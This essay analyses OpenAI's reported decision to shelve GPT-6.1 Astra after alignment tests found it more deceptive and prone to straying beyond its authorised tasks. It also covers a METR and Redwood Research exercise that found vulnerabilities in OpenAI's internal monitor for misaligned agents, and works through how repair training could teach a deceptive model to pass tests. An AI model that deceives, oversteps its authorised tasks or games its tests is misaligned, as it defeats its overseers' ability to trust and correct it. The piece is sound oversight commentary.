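OpenAI had planned to release its AI model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

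A decision not to release needs less evidence than a decision to release, because the company can reverse it next month. A bad test result also counts for more than a good one. OpenAI's decision therefore looks sound on the second question, whether evidence bounded the risk, because the company had no convincing bound and did not release.

The first question is harder to answer. OpenAI evidently had some standard, and the model failed it, but outsiders can't learn from these statements what the pass mark was, how far below it the model fell, or whether the company set it before seeing the results. Without that information, they can't judge whether the standard was strict or the model was unusually bad, or tell whether OpenAI will hold its next model to the same standard.

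Independent tests would have helped. In June, METR published a summary of its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its list of publications up to early November includes no such summary for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Shelving the release also left open whether OpenAI's staff could keep using the model inside the company, where it might have far more access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by AI agents inside the company. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise wasn't specifically about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it bears on the sixth question for any model OpenAI uses internally.

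The decision shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release, which a written policy can't establish. It is less clear how much the company gave up. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a month or two for a replacement. A company willing to skip one version when the next is nearly ready might behave differently if it had nothing else to sell.

A retest also needs more care than a first test. Suppose a company tries to repair a deceptive AI model, and the repair has a 50% chance of working. If the test misses deception 20% of the time, a pass leaves about a 17% chance that the model is still deceptive. But if the repair process sometimes trains models to pass the test without making them honest, so that a deceptive model now passes 80% of the time, that chance rises to 44%. The company would need new tests that played no part in the repair.

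OpenAI could reply that publishing its tests and pass marks would make it easier for developers to train models to pass them, and that its critics should judge it by the release it gave up. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Keeping the exact test questions secret is sensible, but OpenAI could publish the failure rate, the limit and the date it set the limit. That would let outsiders check whether the company applied the same limit to GPT-6.2 Astra, without helping a model cheat.
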